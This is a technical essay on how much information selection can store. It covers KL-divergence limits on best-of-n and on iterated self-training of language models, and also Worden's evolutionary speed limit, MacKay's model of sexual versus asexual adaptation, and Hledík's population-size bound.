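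The limit can be estimated from the original model's outputs, without any training. In tests on two tasks, safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two widely used policy gradient methods, achieved clearly less reward for the same KL divergence. A trained model's KL divergence from the original therefore limits how much it can have improved, but does not determine how much it did. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also notes that selection rules with equal KL divergence can produce different gains.

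### Repeated rounds

Suppose a breeder starts with 1,024 animals and removes the worse half ten times, without breeding any in between. The total shift is 10 bits. The one animal that remains was in the original group and is about 3.2 standard deviations better than that group's average.

If breeding restored the full variation after every round, each round would add another 0.80 standard deviations, and ten rounds would add 8. In the original population, about one animal in 10¹⁵ would be that far above the mean. The final distribution is then 46 bits from the original, although each round produced a shift of only 1 bit. The total exceeds 10 bits because each round's bit measures the distance from that round's own starting population, and KL divergences measured from different starting points do not add up. Hledík and colleagues' limit on stored information allows for this by counting the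 shift once for every parent drawn, rather than once per round.

Mutation and recombination renew the variation in nature, and MacKay's model of truncation selection relies on them. But offspring must also inherit what made their parents successful. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. By the breeder's equation, the offspring's average rises by the heritability times the parents' advantage over the population average. If the heritability is 0.3, selecting the top half as parents raises the next generation's average by only 0.24 standard deviations. The parents' distribution shifts by 1 bit, but the offspring's shifts by only about 0.04 bits if its spread is unchanged.

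Strict selection also uses up variation, because fewer parents carry fewer alleles. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* calculates the best compromise between strict selection and preserving variation for a fully heritable trait that depends on very many sites, each with a small effect. Suppose a breeder can rear 10,000 animals in total. Rearing them all at once and choosing the single best gives a gain of about 3.9 standard deviations. If the population size stays constant, the best plan is to rear about 121 animals in each of 82 generations and keep the top 27% each time, a shift of 1.9 bits per generation. The predicted gain is 57 times the original standard deviation, even without new mutations, because recombination keeps producing new combinations of the existing alleles.

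Simulations with 10,000 sites matched the theory well in small populations. In larger ones the theory predicted too large a response, because selection itself used up the variation. The paper also compares the theory with experiments in which breeders selected maize, mice and fruit flies for 50 generations. The total response was about 10–20% below what the theory predicts from the first generation's response and the population size.

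Retraining a model on its own selected outputs differs from breeding in both inheritance and variation. Inheritance is close to perfect, since the new model learns to imitate the selected outputs. If the grader makes mistakes, though, some outputs are selected by luck, and true quality rises less than the score, much as happens in breeding when heritability is low. Retraining also lacks a reliable source of new variation.

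In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model to match its own best-of-*n* outputs, so that one draw from the new model replaces *n* draws from the old. They note that repeating this *M* times is equivalent to a single round with *n*ᴹ draws. If the training is exact, two rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one round of best-of-16. For Gaussian scores, this raises the mean by 1.77 standard deviations, less than twice the 1.03 from one round of best-of-4. Ten rounds of best-of-2 equal best-of-1,024, which shifts the distribution by 8.6 bits and raises the mean by about 3.2 standard deviations. The final model's outputs come from the far end of the original distribution but not from beyond it, and the programmer never has to compare more than two outputs at a time.

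Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that this ceiling also applies when the choice is partly random. In their model, a user sees *K* outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to *e*ʳ, where *r* is the reward. Training then uses only the picks. Each round raises the average of *e*ʳ by at least

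$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{\text{maximum of } e^{r}}.$$

As in breeding, progress depends on variation. Here nothing renews it, so the variance shrinks towards zero and the model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs it could already produce at the start. If 1 in 1,000 of its original outputs had that reward, the total shift is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many rounds follow.

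Mixing reference data into every round keeps the model from narrowing completely, and Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of *e*ʳ ends up above its starting value. But if the reference data come from the original model, they only restore variation that model already had, whereas mutation and recombination can produce genotypes that no ancestor carried. The strict ceiling also assumes that the retrained model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. A real network does not, because training on one output also changes the probabilities of others, some of which may be better than anything in the selected set.

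## Worden's speed limit for information expressed in organisms

If a population is to stay the same size, a pair of animals with *N* offspring must on average lose all but two of them. In 1995 Robert Worden argued that a species can therefore gain at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. Nei and Felsenstein's formula gives the same number if each adult produces *N*/2 young and a substitution counts as log₂(1/*p*₀) bits. Worden added a different account of what the bits measure and claimed that the limit holds even for species that reproduce sexually. His paper appeared in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, and John Maynard Smith refereed it.

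### Measuring how alike the members of a species are

Worden calls his measure genetic information in the phenotype, or GIP, where the phenotype is an organism's observable traits. GIP is high when the members of a species closely resemble one another. For a trait with *M* possible values, it can be written as

$$\text{GIP} = \log_2 M + \sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the species with value *i*. This is the largest entropy the trait could have, minus the entropy it does have. In Worden's eye-colour example, GIP is therefore zero for the even mixture of blue and brown, and 1 bit when all eyes are blue.

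Worden's other example is body weight. A species whose weights follow a bell curve of 50 ± 5 kg has one more bit of GIP than a species at 50 ± 10 kg, because halving the spread of a bell curve lowers its entropy by one bit. GIP has no absolute zero for such a trait, so Worden uses it only to compare two species, or two generations of the same species. He adds up the GIP of all measurable traits. The total has no simple relation to the size of the genome, which can hold about 2 bits per base pair whether or not that pair affects any trait.

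GIP is a poor measure of adaptation in some cases. If a species evolves from 50 ± 10 kg to 60 ± 10 kg because heavier animals survive better, its GIP does not change. If it reaches 100 ± 20 kg, its GIP falls by one bit. A change from brown eyes to blue throughout a species also leaves its GIP unchanged, although Kimura's measure would give the substitution 14.3 bits if blue began at 1 in 20,000. The two measures agree when all variants are equally common at the start. With 16 such variants, for example, fixing one adds 4 bits by either measure.

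### From surviving offspring to bits

The argument is easiest to follow for asexual reproduction without mutation, with *N*/2 young per parent. In a population of constant size, the average young animal survives to breed with probability 2/*N*. No type can do better than to have all its young survive, so its share of the population can grow by a factor of at most *N*/2 per generation, and by at most (*N*/2)ᵗ in *t* generations. If all *M* variants start with a share of 1/*M*, then

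$$\text{GIP after } t \text{ generations} = \sum_i p_i \log_2 (M p_i) \le t \log_2\frac{N}{2}.$$

Unequal starting shares can add only a fixed amount to this, so they do not affect the long-run average. The derivation assumes that types differ in survival rather than in how many young they produce.

With *N* = 4, half of the young survive. The best type can at most double its share, so the limit is log₂ 2, or 1 bit per generation. With *N* = 16, one in eight survives, the best type can multiply its share by at most eight, and the limit is 3 bits. These 3 bits are for the species as a whole, not for each couple, according to the discussion site LessWrong's summary of the debate. A million couples do not gain three million bits, because they all contribute to a single set of frequencies.

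Deaths unrelated to genes lower the limit. If 12 of the 16 young die this way, selection can act only on the remaining four, and the limit falls from 3 bits to 1. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* therefore puts mammals at roughly 1 bit, even though many have more than four young. One comment under the post argues that failed pregnancies and infant deaths should be counted, which would put *N* for humans at eight to twelve and the limit between 2 and 2.6 bits.

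The limit applies to all of an organism's traits combined. If *N* is 4 and ten independent traits affect survival equally, the best combination can double its share in a generation, but the share of the favoured version of each trait can grow only by a factor of 2^(1/10), or about 1.07, which is a tenth of a bit. Worden expected a single part of the body to gain a small fraction of a bit per generation, and the whole organism a few bits.

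*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an online essay critical of Worden, points out that the limit rises with the logarithm of the selection pressure, and that some organisms are under very strong selection. For a fish that lays a million eggs, log₂(*N*/2) is about 19 bits. The essay also objects that Worden leaves out selection among sperm, which can change gene frequencies without any animal dying or failing to breed. This could matter for genes that are active in sperm, but a sperm cell's success doesn't depend on how well the genes for eyes or antlers work.

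Worden himself allows one exception to the limit. Suppose a single gene has switched off eye growth in moles, while the rest of the genetic specification for eyes remains intact. If some moles later took to living above ground, their descendants could recover working eyes within a few generations, far exceeding the limit. Worden therefore claims the limit only as a long-term average, assuming that most evolution is innovation rather than rediscovery. The length of the averaging period matters because he applies the limit to the last two million years of human brain evolution.

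### Sex and recombination

Recombination undermines the derivation above, because a combination of alleles no longer has to come from earlier copies of itself. Two parents can produce a combination that neither of them carries, so its share can grow by more than a factor of *N*/2.

Most of the 1995 paper was about extending the limit to such cases. Worden treated recombination at length, although *No Speed Limit For Evolution* says that he neglected it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Yudkowsky's post, quoted the relevant passage, in which Worden showed that crossing (the exchange of segments between chromosomes) always lowers one measure of genetic information. Worden conceded that this was "not quite the same as proving" the result for the measure he needed, but called it a powerful plausibility argument.

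Crossing can speed up evolution even when it lowers the information in the generation in which it happens. In Maynard Smith's example, a population has 100 sites of equal effect, and the favourable allele at each site starts at a frequency of 0.5. Suppose each site controls a visible either/or trait, so that GIP applies, and each pair has four young, of which the better half survive. Worden's limit is then 1 bit per generation. The result below also assumes that the population is very large and that mating mixes the alleles thoroughly.

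| Generations | Frequency of favourable alleles | GIP summed over traits | Worden's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.8 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.1 bits | 3 bits |
| 5 | 0.70 | 11 bits | 5 bits |
| 10 | 0.86 | 42 bits | 10 bits |

Worden's intuition is right in the first generation. The survivors' distribution is exactly 1 bit away from the original, and mixing reduces this to 0.5 bits by breaking up the survivors' combinations of alleles. But mixing also produces individuals with more favourable alleles than either parent had, which the next round of selection can pick out. After ten rounds, the average is 86 favourable alleles with mixing, compared with about 67 without it, because selection alone would only isolate the top 1 in 1,024 of the original types.

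The excess over the limit is therefore real even in Worden's own measure. But the excess depends on each site adding to an individual's score independently of the others, an assumption Worden rejects as biologically absurd.

Simulations by Yudkowsky and Wei Dai support the same conclusion, although they measured how much information selection can maintain against mutation rather than how fast it accumulates. Yudkowsky also gave each pair four young and kept the better half. With a mutation probability of 0.1, he expected one bit of selection to support 10 bits, but the population held about 20. Wei Dai, using 1,000 individuals with 1,000 sites each, found that halving the mutation rate roughly quadrupled the information the population could maintain. When another commenter switched the program to asexual reproduction, the information maintained fell to about a third and halving the mutation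 rate only doubled it, so the one-bit argument held in these simulations only when reproduction was asexual.

Worden conceded in 2022 that his mathematics was not rigorous and that he might have overlooked some complication. He expected any such error to be small compared with everything else that slows evolution, above all the time useful mutations take to appear. In the table, however, the error is a factor of four after ten generations.

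He also gave an example to show why sex should make little difference. In it, a new sense organ requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. Only one individual in 2⁴⁰ would have the whole organ by chance, so it has to evolve in steps. The example uses ten steps of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One individual in 16 has the first step by chance, and with a 2% advantage this type needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten steps therefore take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could not think of a way for sex to speed up the spread of a fitter type.

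Worden gets 1,300 generations by assuming that each step starts only after the previous one is complete. That is reasonable if the steps build on each other, as a nerve is useless until it has something to connect to. If the ten improvements help independently, a sexual population can spread them all at once and combine them in the same individuals, which takes about 130 generations. An asexual population can do this only if some individual already has all ten or acquires the missing ones by mutation.

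### Divided and finite populations

Worden claimed that temporarily isolated groups cannot exceed the limit either. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought they could, because each group might gain its own bits and pass them on through occasional interbreeding. The definition of GIP supports Worden here, because it uses trait frequencies across the whole species. Suppose a species lives on ten equally populated islands, and each island fixes the favourable version of a different trait while the other nine traits stay at 50:50. Each island has gained 1 bit. Across the species, however, each favourable version has a frequency of only 0.55, which contributes 0.007 bits, so the ten traits together contribute 0.07 bits. The improvements count fully only once they have spread to all the islands, which takes further selection.

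The argument is harder to apply to finite populations because it treats frequencies as if selection alone determined them. Drift, like selection, makes the members of a population more alike, and this raises the GIP without adding useful design information. In a population with 100 genome copies and 1,000 independent either/or traits, each split 50:50, drift alone raises the GIP by about 7 bits in a single generation, more than the limit allows for *N* = 16. New mutations offset this effect in the long run, so the limit might still hold as an average, but over shorter periods a rise in GIP is weak evidence of selection.

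Stored information, as Hledík and colleagues define it, avoids the problem because it excludes what drift would have done anyway. In *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins instead treats selective breeding as a channel whose capacity limits how much information selection can put into a genome. He then calculates the greatest complexity that selection can achieve at a given mutation rate, with separate models for sexual and asexual reproduction.

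### Absolute and relative fitness

MacKay attributed the disagreement between his result and Worden's to their different definitions of fitness. In Worden's model, an individual's genotype fixes its probability of having children, regardless of who else is alive. In MacKay's, individuals compete, and their reproductive success depends on how they rank against the others. Worden replied that this difference was "a red herring" with little effect on his results.

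Worden is right when there is no recombination. The best type's share of the population can grow by a factor of at most *N*/2, whether its offspring survive by meeting a fixed standard or by outcompeting others.

With recombination, it makes a large difference whether the standard for survival rises or stays fixed. In the example with 100 sites, half of the young die in every generation, so the standard keeps rising. An individual with 60 favourable alleles is well above average at the start but would almost certainly die ten generations later. If the standard is instead fixed so that everyone with at least 50 favourable alleles survives, half of the young die in the first generation, only about a fifth in the second, and fewer after that. After four generations, the average is about 58 favourable alleles under the fixed standard and 66 under the rising one. The GIP is 1.8 bits under the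 fixed standard, which is within Worden's limit of 4, and 7.3 bits under the rising one.

Fixed survival probabilities cannot keep selection that strong indefinitely. If half of the young survive at the start, average survival can at most double, since all of them would then survive. By then the population would be doubling every generation, and overcrowding would start to kill. Selection would stay weak if these deaths were random, but if the least fit died, fitness would be relative, as in MacKay's model. The better model for a species therefore depends on what limits its numbers, as in the dispute over Haldane's cost.

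## MacKay's model with and without sex

MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, asked how fast a population like the one in Maynard Smith's example gains favourable alleles when the genome can have any number of sites. He found that without sex it gains roughly one per generation, however long the genome. With sex, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of sites, reaching thousands for 10⁸ sites. MacKay first circulated the result in 1999 and later learned that researchers studying genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by imitating breeding) had already noted the square-root relationship.

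In the model, *N* individuals each have a genome of *G* sites, and each site is either correct or incorrect. An individual's fitness is its number of correct sites. Every generation, the *N* parents produce 2*N* children and die, and the *N* children with the most correct sites survive to breed. A random genome has half its sites correct. The question is how quickly selection raises the fraction of correct sites, *f*, from 1/2 to 1.

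In the asexual version, each individual has two children, which are randomly mutated copies of it. In the sexual version, individuals pair up at random and each couple has four children. A child inherits each site from either parent with equal probability.

### Mutation alone

Suppose that copying a genome flips *k* sites on average. A flip corrects a site with probability 1 − *f* and spoils it with probability *f*, so *k* flips lower the number of correct sites by (2*f* − 1)*k* on average. They also make the children differ from one another, with a standard deviation of √*k*. Variation among the parents raises this spread to about 1.25√*k*. Keeping the better half then raises the average by 0.80 standard deviations, or √*k* sites. The net gain per generation is

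$$\sqrt{k} - (2f-1)k.$$

A higher mutation rate gives selection more variation to work with but also does more damage. The best compromise is *k* = 1/[4(2*f* − 1)²], for which the gain is

$$\frac{1}{4(2f-1)}.$$

When 75% of sites are correct, the best rate is one mutation per genome, and the population gains half a correct site per generation. Close to 100%, the best rate is one mutation in every four genomes, and the gain falls to a quarter of a site. The gain does not depend on the length of the genome. The population can advance much faster only near 50%, where a random flip is almost as likely to help as to harm. At 51%, the best gain is 12.5 sites per generation.

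If the mutation rate stays at its best value throughout, going from half correct to fully correct takes *G* generations. A genome of 10⁸ sites takes 64 million generations to reach 90% and 100 million to reach 100%. The derivation assumes that the children's scores follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when most children have no mutations. However, MacKay found that his simulations did not differ grossly from the theory.

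### Mixing two genomes

Recombination also makes children differ from one another, but it does not lower their scores on average. If two parents each have 75% of 10⁸ sites correct, with the errors scattered independently, they differ at 37.5 million sites. The child has an even chance of getting the correct allele at each of these sites, so its expected score equals its parents' score. The standard deviation among the couple's children is about 3,100 sites. In an asexual population at the same stage, with the best mutation rate, children's scores vary by little more than one site.

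In general, the coin tosses contribute a variance of *f*(1 − *f*)*G*/2. Differences between couples add some more, though selection keeps these differences small. When MacKay put the two together, he found that keeping the better half of the children raises the average score by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi+2}}\,\sqrt{f(1-f)\,G} \approx 0.62\sqrt{f(1-f)\,G}$$

sites per generation. At 75% correct, with 10⁸ sites, the gain is 2,700 sites per generation, compared with half a site without sex.

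Adding up these gains from a start at *f* = 1/2 gives a curve shaped like part of a sine wave:

$$f(t) = \frac12\left[1+\sin\left(\frac{0.62\,t}{\sqrt G}\right)\right].$$

The curve reaches 1 after about 2.5√*G* generations, or 25,000 for 10⁸ sites. It rises fastest at first and flattens towards the end, when the parents have few differences left to mix. For the population with 100 sites in Worden's section, the formula gives an average of 79 favourable alleles after ten generations. The figure there was higher, at 86, because the calculation assumed that mating thoroughly mixes the alleles of the whole population in every generation, whereas in MacKay's model each child has only two parents.

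In a simulation with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 sites, the sexual population followed the predicted curve closely. The formula predicts that it would take 80 generations to get every site right. An asexual population with a fixed rate of one mutation in every four genomes would need about 1,400.

The result does not depend on removing exactly the worse half. If individuals instead compete in random pairs and the fitter of each pair survives, progress is slower by a factor of √2. MacKay expected other selection rules that favour higher scores to behave similarly.

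### Population size, chromosomes and mutation

The formula for the sexual population assumes that both alleles remain available at every site. In a small population, some incorrect alleles spread to everyone because they happen to be in otherwise good genomes. Without mutation, those sites can never regain the correct allele. In MacKay's simulations, the theory fitted poorly when *N* was below about √*G*. He cites an analysis of a similar model in which avoiding such losses requires a population of about √*G*(log *G*)². For 10⁸ sites this is several million individuals, whereas Worden cites an estimate of around 10,000 for the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens*.

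The model also mixes genomes site by site, whereas a real child usually inherits long stretches of each chromosome intact. MacKay tried two more realistic versions, in which the child's genome switches from one parent's sequence to the other's about once every 20 sites. Large populations evolved about as fast as before, but a population had to be larger to avoid losing correct alleles. A human egg or sperm has only a few dozen such switches in about three billion DNA letters, so the simulations are weak evidence about how close a human population could come to the √*G* rate.

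Mutation slows adaptation in both kinds of population, but a sexual population can tolerate far more of it. Without sex, a population whose genomes are almost fully correct can tolerate a mutation rate of about 1/*G* per site, or one new error per genome. With sex, the limit is of order 1/√*G*. At 90% correct with 10⁸ sites, MacKay's formulas put the limit at 1.6 errors per genome without sex and about 1,900 with it. MacKay notes in his draft that the constant factors in this part still need checking, so the scaling is more reliable than the exact numbers.

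An asexual species could in principle compensate by having more children. If copying introduces ten errors per genome on average, only about one child in 22,000 (e¹⁰) has no new errors, so a mother would need roughly that many children to have one as fit as herself. The required number of children grows exponentially with the average number of errors.

MacKay also tested whether the advantage of sex is large enough to keep it from dying out. In his simulation, one gene determined whether an individual reproduced sexually. An asexual mother had as many children as a sexual couple and passed on her whole genome, which gave the asexual gene a large initial advantage. While fitness was rising, asexual lineages appeared but vanished within a couple of generations because their sexual relatives overtook them. Once fitness had peaked, asexual lineages took over with one mutation per genome, but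 never with four.

### Is a correct site worth a bit?

MacKay states his result in bits per generation, but he derives it by counting correct sites. The two measures agree only if each additional correct site in an average genome adds about one bit of information. Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines the information he is counting. He argues that the number of correct sites means something only to a privileged observer who already knows which state is correct at each site, and that no such observer exists.

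Watkins gives a definition that needs no such observer. He imagines a prisoner, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She picks a target genome and keeps breeding from the flies that match it best. Her friend Bob then catches one of the flies she releases and reads its genome. Bob does not know the target beforehand, so whatever he learns about it must have come from Alice's selection. If every target is equally likely and the flies match it at a fraction *f* of their sites, one fly's genome gives Bob at least

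$$G\,[1-h(f)]$$

bits, where *h* is the entropy of a verdict with pass rate *f*, the *H*(*p*) defined at the start. This is the information stored in a genome relative to a random one. It also equals Worden's own measure, GIP, if each site controls one visible either/or trait.

Bob is limited to one fly because a whole population can reveal far more. In a large enough population, the correct allele becomes the more common one at every site after a single generation of selection. Someone who counted all the alleles would then know all *G* correct states. MacKay points this out and notes that only a global observer could obtain this information. No individual fly contains it, so it cannot help a fly develop or survive.

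The table below applies Watkins's formula to MacKay's sexual population with 10⁸ sites. Neither source contains this calculation. The calculation starts from random genomes and assumes a population large enough that no correct allele disappears.

| Generations | Correct sites gained | Stored information | Average per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 32,000 | 30 bits | 3 bits |
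| 100 | 310,000 | 2,800 bits | 28 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.1 million | 280,000 bits | 280 bits |
| 10,000 | 29 million | 26 million bits | 2,600 bits |
| 25,000 | 50 million | 100 million bits | 4,000 bits |

The first generation gains 0.4√*G*, or 4,000, correct sites, but stores only half a bit. The correct allele's frequency has risen from 50% to just 50.004% at each site, so seeing which allele a fly has at one site gives Bob almost no information about the target. Seeing the alleles at all 10⁸ sites gives him half a bit in total.

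Early in the climb, the gain in correct sites is proportional to the number of generations, but stored information grows with the square of that number. The information gain peaks at about 6,000 bits per generation, when 92% of sites are correct. By then the population gains only 1,700 correct sites per generation, but each adds 3.5 bits. The average over the whole climb is 0.4√*G* bits per generation, so MacKay's √*G* is right as a long-run average but badly wrong for the first few generations.

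MacKay's measure, which is based on Kimura's, would give about 8,000 bits for the first generation. It tracks the probability of assembling a fully correct genome by drawing each site at random from the population. That probability rises enormously in the first generation but remains negligible. Stored information also takes into account the sites where a fly still has the wrong allele, and in the first generation these almost cancel the gain from the correct ones. By the end no wrong alleles remain, and both measures give *G* bits.

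Others have defined the information in similar ways. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* uses an entropy that measures how strongly selection has clustered a population around a particular genotype. Worden is therefore wrong that the quantity cannot be defined, although he is right that the number of correct sites is not itself a number of bits.

Such rates are compatible with a shift of one bit per round, because Hledík and colleagues' limit counts that shift once for every parent.

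### Is fitness additive?

Worden objects mainly to the assumption that fitness is additive. MacKay mostly uses "site" to mean a single DNA letter. If fitness were the number of correct letters, one could improve an enzyme steadily by correcting its letters one at a time, in any order. But an enzyme works only if its chain of amino acids folds into the right shape, and the effect of one letter on the fold depends on many others. Whole genes interact too. Cells extract energy from food through a chain of reactions, each with its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the chain stops. Worden concludes that fitness is at least a product of many factors, so a single factor of zero makes fitness zero.

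Making performance a product instead of a sum is less of a problem for the model than MacKay suggests, as long as no factor is zero. Suppose that each incorrect site lowers an individual's performance by 1%. Individuals with more correct sites still perform better, so the ranking is the same as for a sum. Keeping the better half depends only on the ranking, so the population evolves exactly as in MacKay's model.

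If the product instead gives each individual's chance of survival, with no competition by rank, sex makes no difference in an infinite population where alleles at different sites start out uncorrelated. Felsenstein (1988), in *Sex and the Evolution of Recombination*, recalls his earlier proof that such selection creates no correlations between sites, so recombination doesn't change how common each combination of alleles is. But in an infinite population every combination already exists. In a real population, most of the best combinations are missing at the start, and recombination can still produce them.

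Worden also argues that additive fitness allows only *G* + 1 different scores, so either the genome carries very little information about the organism or vast numbers of different organisms are equally fit. But these ties arise because the model gives every site the same effect, and most would disappear if the effects differed slightly. The number of possible scores also doesn't limit how much information the genome can carry. A lock with a ten-digit combination is either open or shut, but it takes 33 bits to specify the combination that opens it.

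MacKay's argument requires only that many possible changes have small effects on fitness that roughly add up. He also conjectured, mainly about early life, that errors in protein production could make even the evolution of enzymes more gradual. If a cell occasionally misreads its DNA, a gene one letter away from coding for a working enzyme will sometimes yield a working copy by mistake. One working copy in a thousand could help the cell, so selection would favour genes close to the right sequence before any gene has reached it.

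### When sites interact

MacKay tested interaction between sites directly by arranging them in pairs and counting a pair as correct only if its two sites differ. A 1 is then correct next to a 0 and incorrect next to another 1, so no allele is good or bad in itself. He simulated 100 individuals with 1,000 pairs and two mutations per genome. The sexual population fell behind the asexual one at first, but later overtook it because it was better at removing harmful mutations. A population without interaction improved faster than one with it. Worden writes that the √*G* rate held in all of MacKay's variants, but the sexual population's slow start here is an exception.

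Sex is a handicap at first because it breaks up correct pairs. Suppose one parent has 01 and the other has 10. Both pairs are correct, but a child that takes each site at random from either parent gets an incorrect pair, 00 or 11, half the time.

*Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) generalises the model to blocks of any size, scoring each block by whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. It works out the equations for pairs, where 00 and 11 are correct. If 0 and 1 are exactly equally common, selection makes 00 and 11 more frequent, but thorough mixing undoes the whole gain in the next generation.

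Their equations also imply that this balance is unstable. If chance makes 1 slightly more common than 0 at both sites of a pair, a 1 is more likely than a 0 to find a matching partner, so selection favours it. With 1,000 pairs, the imbalance at first grows by about 2.5% per generation, doubling every 28 generations. Once it is large, each allele has a clear advantage or disadvantage, and recombination helps again. The growth rate falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, so in a large enough population pairwise interaction delays the climb but barely changes its √*G* scaling.

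Large blocks are much harder for a sexual population. In a block of ten sites, changing any one site switches the block between correct and incorrect, so whether a 1 is better than a 0 at that site depends on all nine others. If 1 has a frequency of 55% at each of those nine, the average advantage of a 1 at the tenth is a billionth of what it would be if the nine were fixed. Sex also keeps breaking up correct blocks, which an asexual individual passes on intact unless they mutate. Recombination therefore speeds up adaptation only if alleles help or harm on average across the many genomes they occur in. A new protein that works only when dozens of letters are right at once does not meet this condition.

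Many traits do seem to be additive. Human height, for example, depends on thousands of sites whose small effects roughly add up. Long breeding experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies also came fairly close to the predictions of a theory based on many small effects. But even if a trait is additive, fitness may not be. If medium height is best for survival, an allele that adds a centimetre helps short people and harms tall ones, and its advantage disappears once the average height reaches the optimum. The breeders avoided this problem by always selecting in the same direction, as in MacKay's model.

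A more serious difficulty in practice is that MacKay's population starts with the correct allele at a frequency of about 50% at every site. Worden points out that harmful alleles should vastly outnumber good ones, and that a population may wait many generations for a good one to appear. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accordingly describes the gain as growing with the square root of the number of beneficial mutations entering the population. This matches √*G*, up to a constant factor, only if that number is proportional to the size of the genome. If only 10,000 of the 10⁸ sites vary, each with both alleles equally common, the first generation gains 40 correct sites instead of 4,000.

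## Why population size raises the limit, and what mutation takes back

Every individual in a new generation needs a parent, so producing a generation of 10,000 takes at least 10,000 draws from the possible parents, and selection biases every draw. Hledík and colleagues add up these biases to get their limit, so the limit grows with population size.

Small biases add up in the same way over repeated coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time instead of 50%, the distribution of a single toss shifts by only 0.03 bits, and one toss reveals almost nothing about the coin. The distribution of 1,000 tosses shifts by 29 bits, and anyone who counts the heads can be practically certain that the coin is biased.

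The limit on the information gained in one generation is

$$\Delta D \le k\,N\,C,$$

where *N* is the population size and *k* is the number of parents per individual that selection influences. In an asexual population *k* is 1, and in a sexual one it is 2 if selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection in bits:

$$C = \sum_g x_g\,w_g \log_2 w_g.$$

Here *x*_g is the frequency of genotype *g*, and *w*_g is its fitness relative to the population average. *C* is the KL divergence between the parents' distribution and that of the whole population, so it is 1 bit when only the top half breeds. When fitness differences are small, *C* is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. For example, *C* is about 0.03 bits when individuals' expected numbers of offspring have a standard deviation of 20% of the average.

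Hledík and colleagues apply this value to an example population of 10,000 in which selection acts on both parents. The limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's estimate of 0.29. Over a million generations it comes to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold.

They think selection probably stored less than this. Some of the selection was probably strong, which yields fewer bits for the same cost of selection, and selection that changes direction undoes earlier adaptation. The example also assumes that all 0.03 bits go towards new information and none towards removing harmful mutations.

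### Deriving the limit

Imagine replaying evolution many times with selection and many times without it. Let *X*ₜ be the composition of the population in generation *t*, meaning the frequency of every genotype, and let *D*(*X*ₜ) be the KL divergence between its distributions in the two sets of replays. The whole history from generation 0 to generation *T* also has a KL divergence. The chain rule for KL divergence allows us to add it up either forwards or backwards in time:

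$$D(X_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D(X_{t+1}|X_t) \;=\; D(X_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D(X_t|X_{t+1}).$$

The left side begins with the initial population and adds the effect of selection in each generation. The right side begins with the final population and adds the effect of selection on the route that led there. KL divergences are never negative, so leaving out the sum on the right gives

$$D(X_T)-D(X_0) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D(X_{t+1}|X_t).$$

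Hledík (2024), in *Genetic information and biological optimization*, calculates the effect of selection in one generation for several standard models of a finite population. In the simplest model, the parents of the next generation are *kN* independent draws. A draw produces genotype *g* with probability *x*_g without selection and *x*_g*w*_g with it, so each draw contributes *C* bits, for a total of *kNC*. Mutation and recombination happen afterwards and work the same way with or without selection, so they add nothing.

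The value of *k* depends on when selection acts. If parents mate at random and selection then acts on their young, each survivor counts as one selective draw, so *k* is 1 even in a sexual species. If selection acts differently on males and females, the limit is *N* times the sum of their two costs.

The limit applies to the composition of the population, which can contain far more information than any one genome, as it does in the first generation of MacKay's model. The total information in a genome therefore cannot exceed the limit and may be far below it.

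The limit helps explain why MacKay's fast rate needs a large population. With 10⁸ sites, his sexual population stores an average of 4,000 bits per generation in each genome. Selection that keeps half the young supplies only one or two bits per survivor, so a population of a few hundred could not sustain that rate.

### What strong selection wastes

Suppose a favourable allele A appears as a single copy in a population of 100, with one genome copy per individual and no further mutation. Drift alone would fix A 1% of the time. The table shows how much information selection stores by raising that chance. All but the last row use standard approximations for weak selection.

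| Advantage of A | Chance of fixation | Stored information | Bits stored per bit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.00007 bits | about 100 |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.009 bits | about 95 |
| 3% | 5.8% | 0.08 bits | about 75 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.5 bits | about 45 |
| Only carriers of A breed | 100% | 6.6 bits | 1 |

In the last row, A takes over in a single generation. Each of the 100 draws has to produce the one carrier, which takes 6.6 bits of selection per draw, so the limit would allow 664 bits. But drift would eventually have made everyone a descendant of one of the original 100 anyway. Selection only had to determine which one, and that takes 6.6 bits in total. The rest of the selection made the takeover happen in one generation, and the final population doesn't show how long it took.

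Kimura and Worden both found a limit of one bit per bit of cost, which does not depend on population size. Hledík and colleagues say these limits are stricter because both calculations left out drift.

When selection is weak, A spreads mostly by luck, and selection only slightly raises its chances. This is almost 100 times as efficient in a population of 100, but each new mutation stores very little information, so a population can gain many bits per generation this way only if selection acts weakly on a very large number of sites at once. Efficiency starts to fall once the advantage exceeds roughly 1/*N*, so what counts as weak depends on the population size. The threshold is about 1% in the table but only 0.01% in a population of 10,000.

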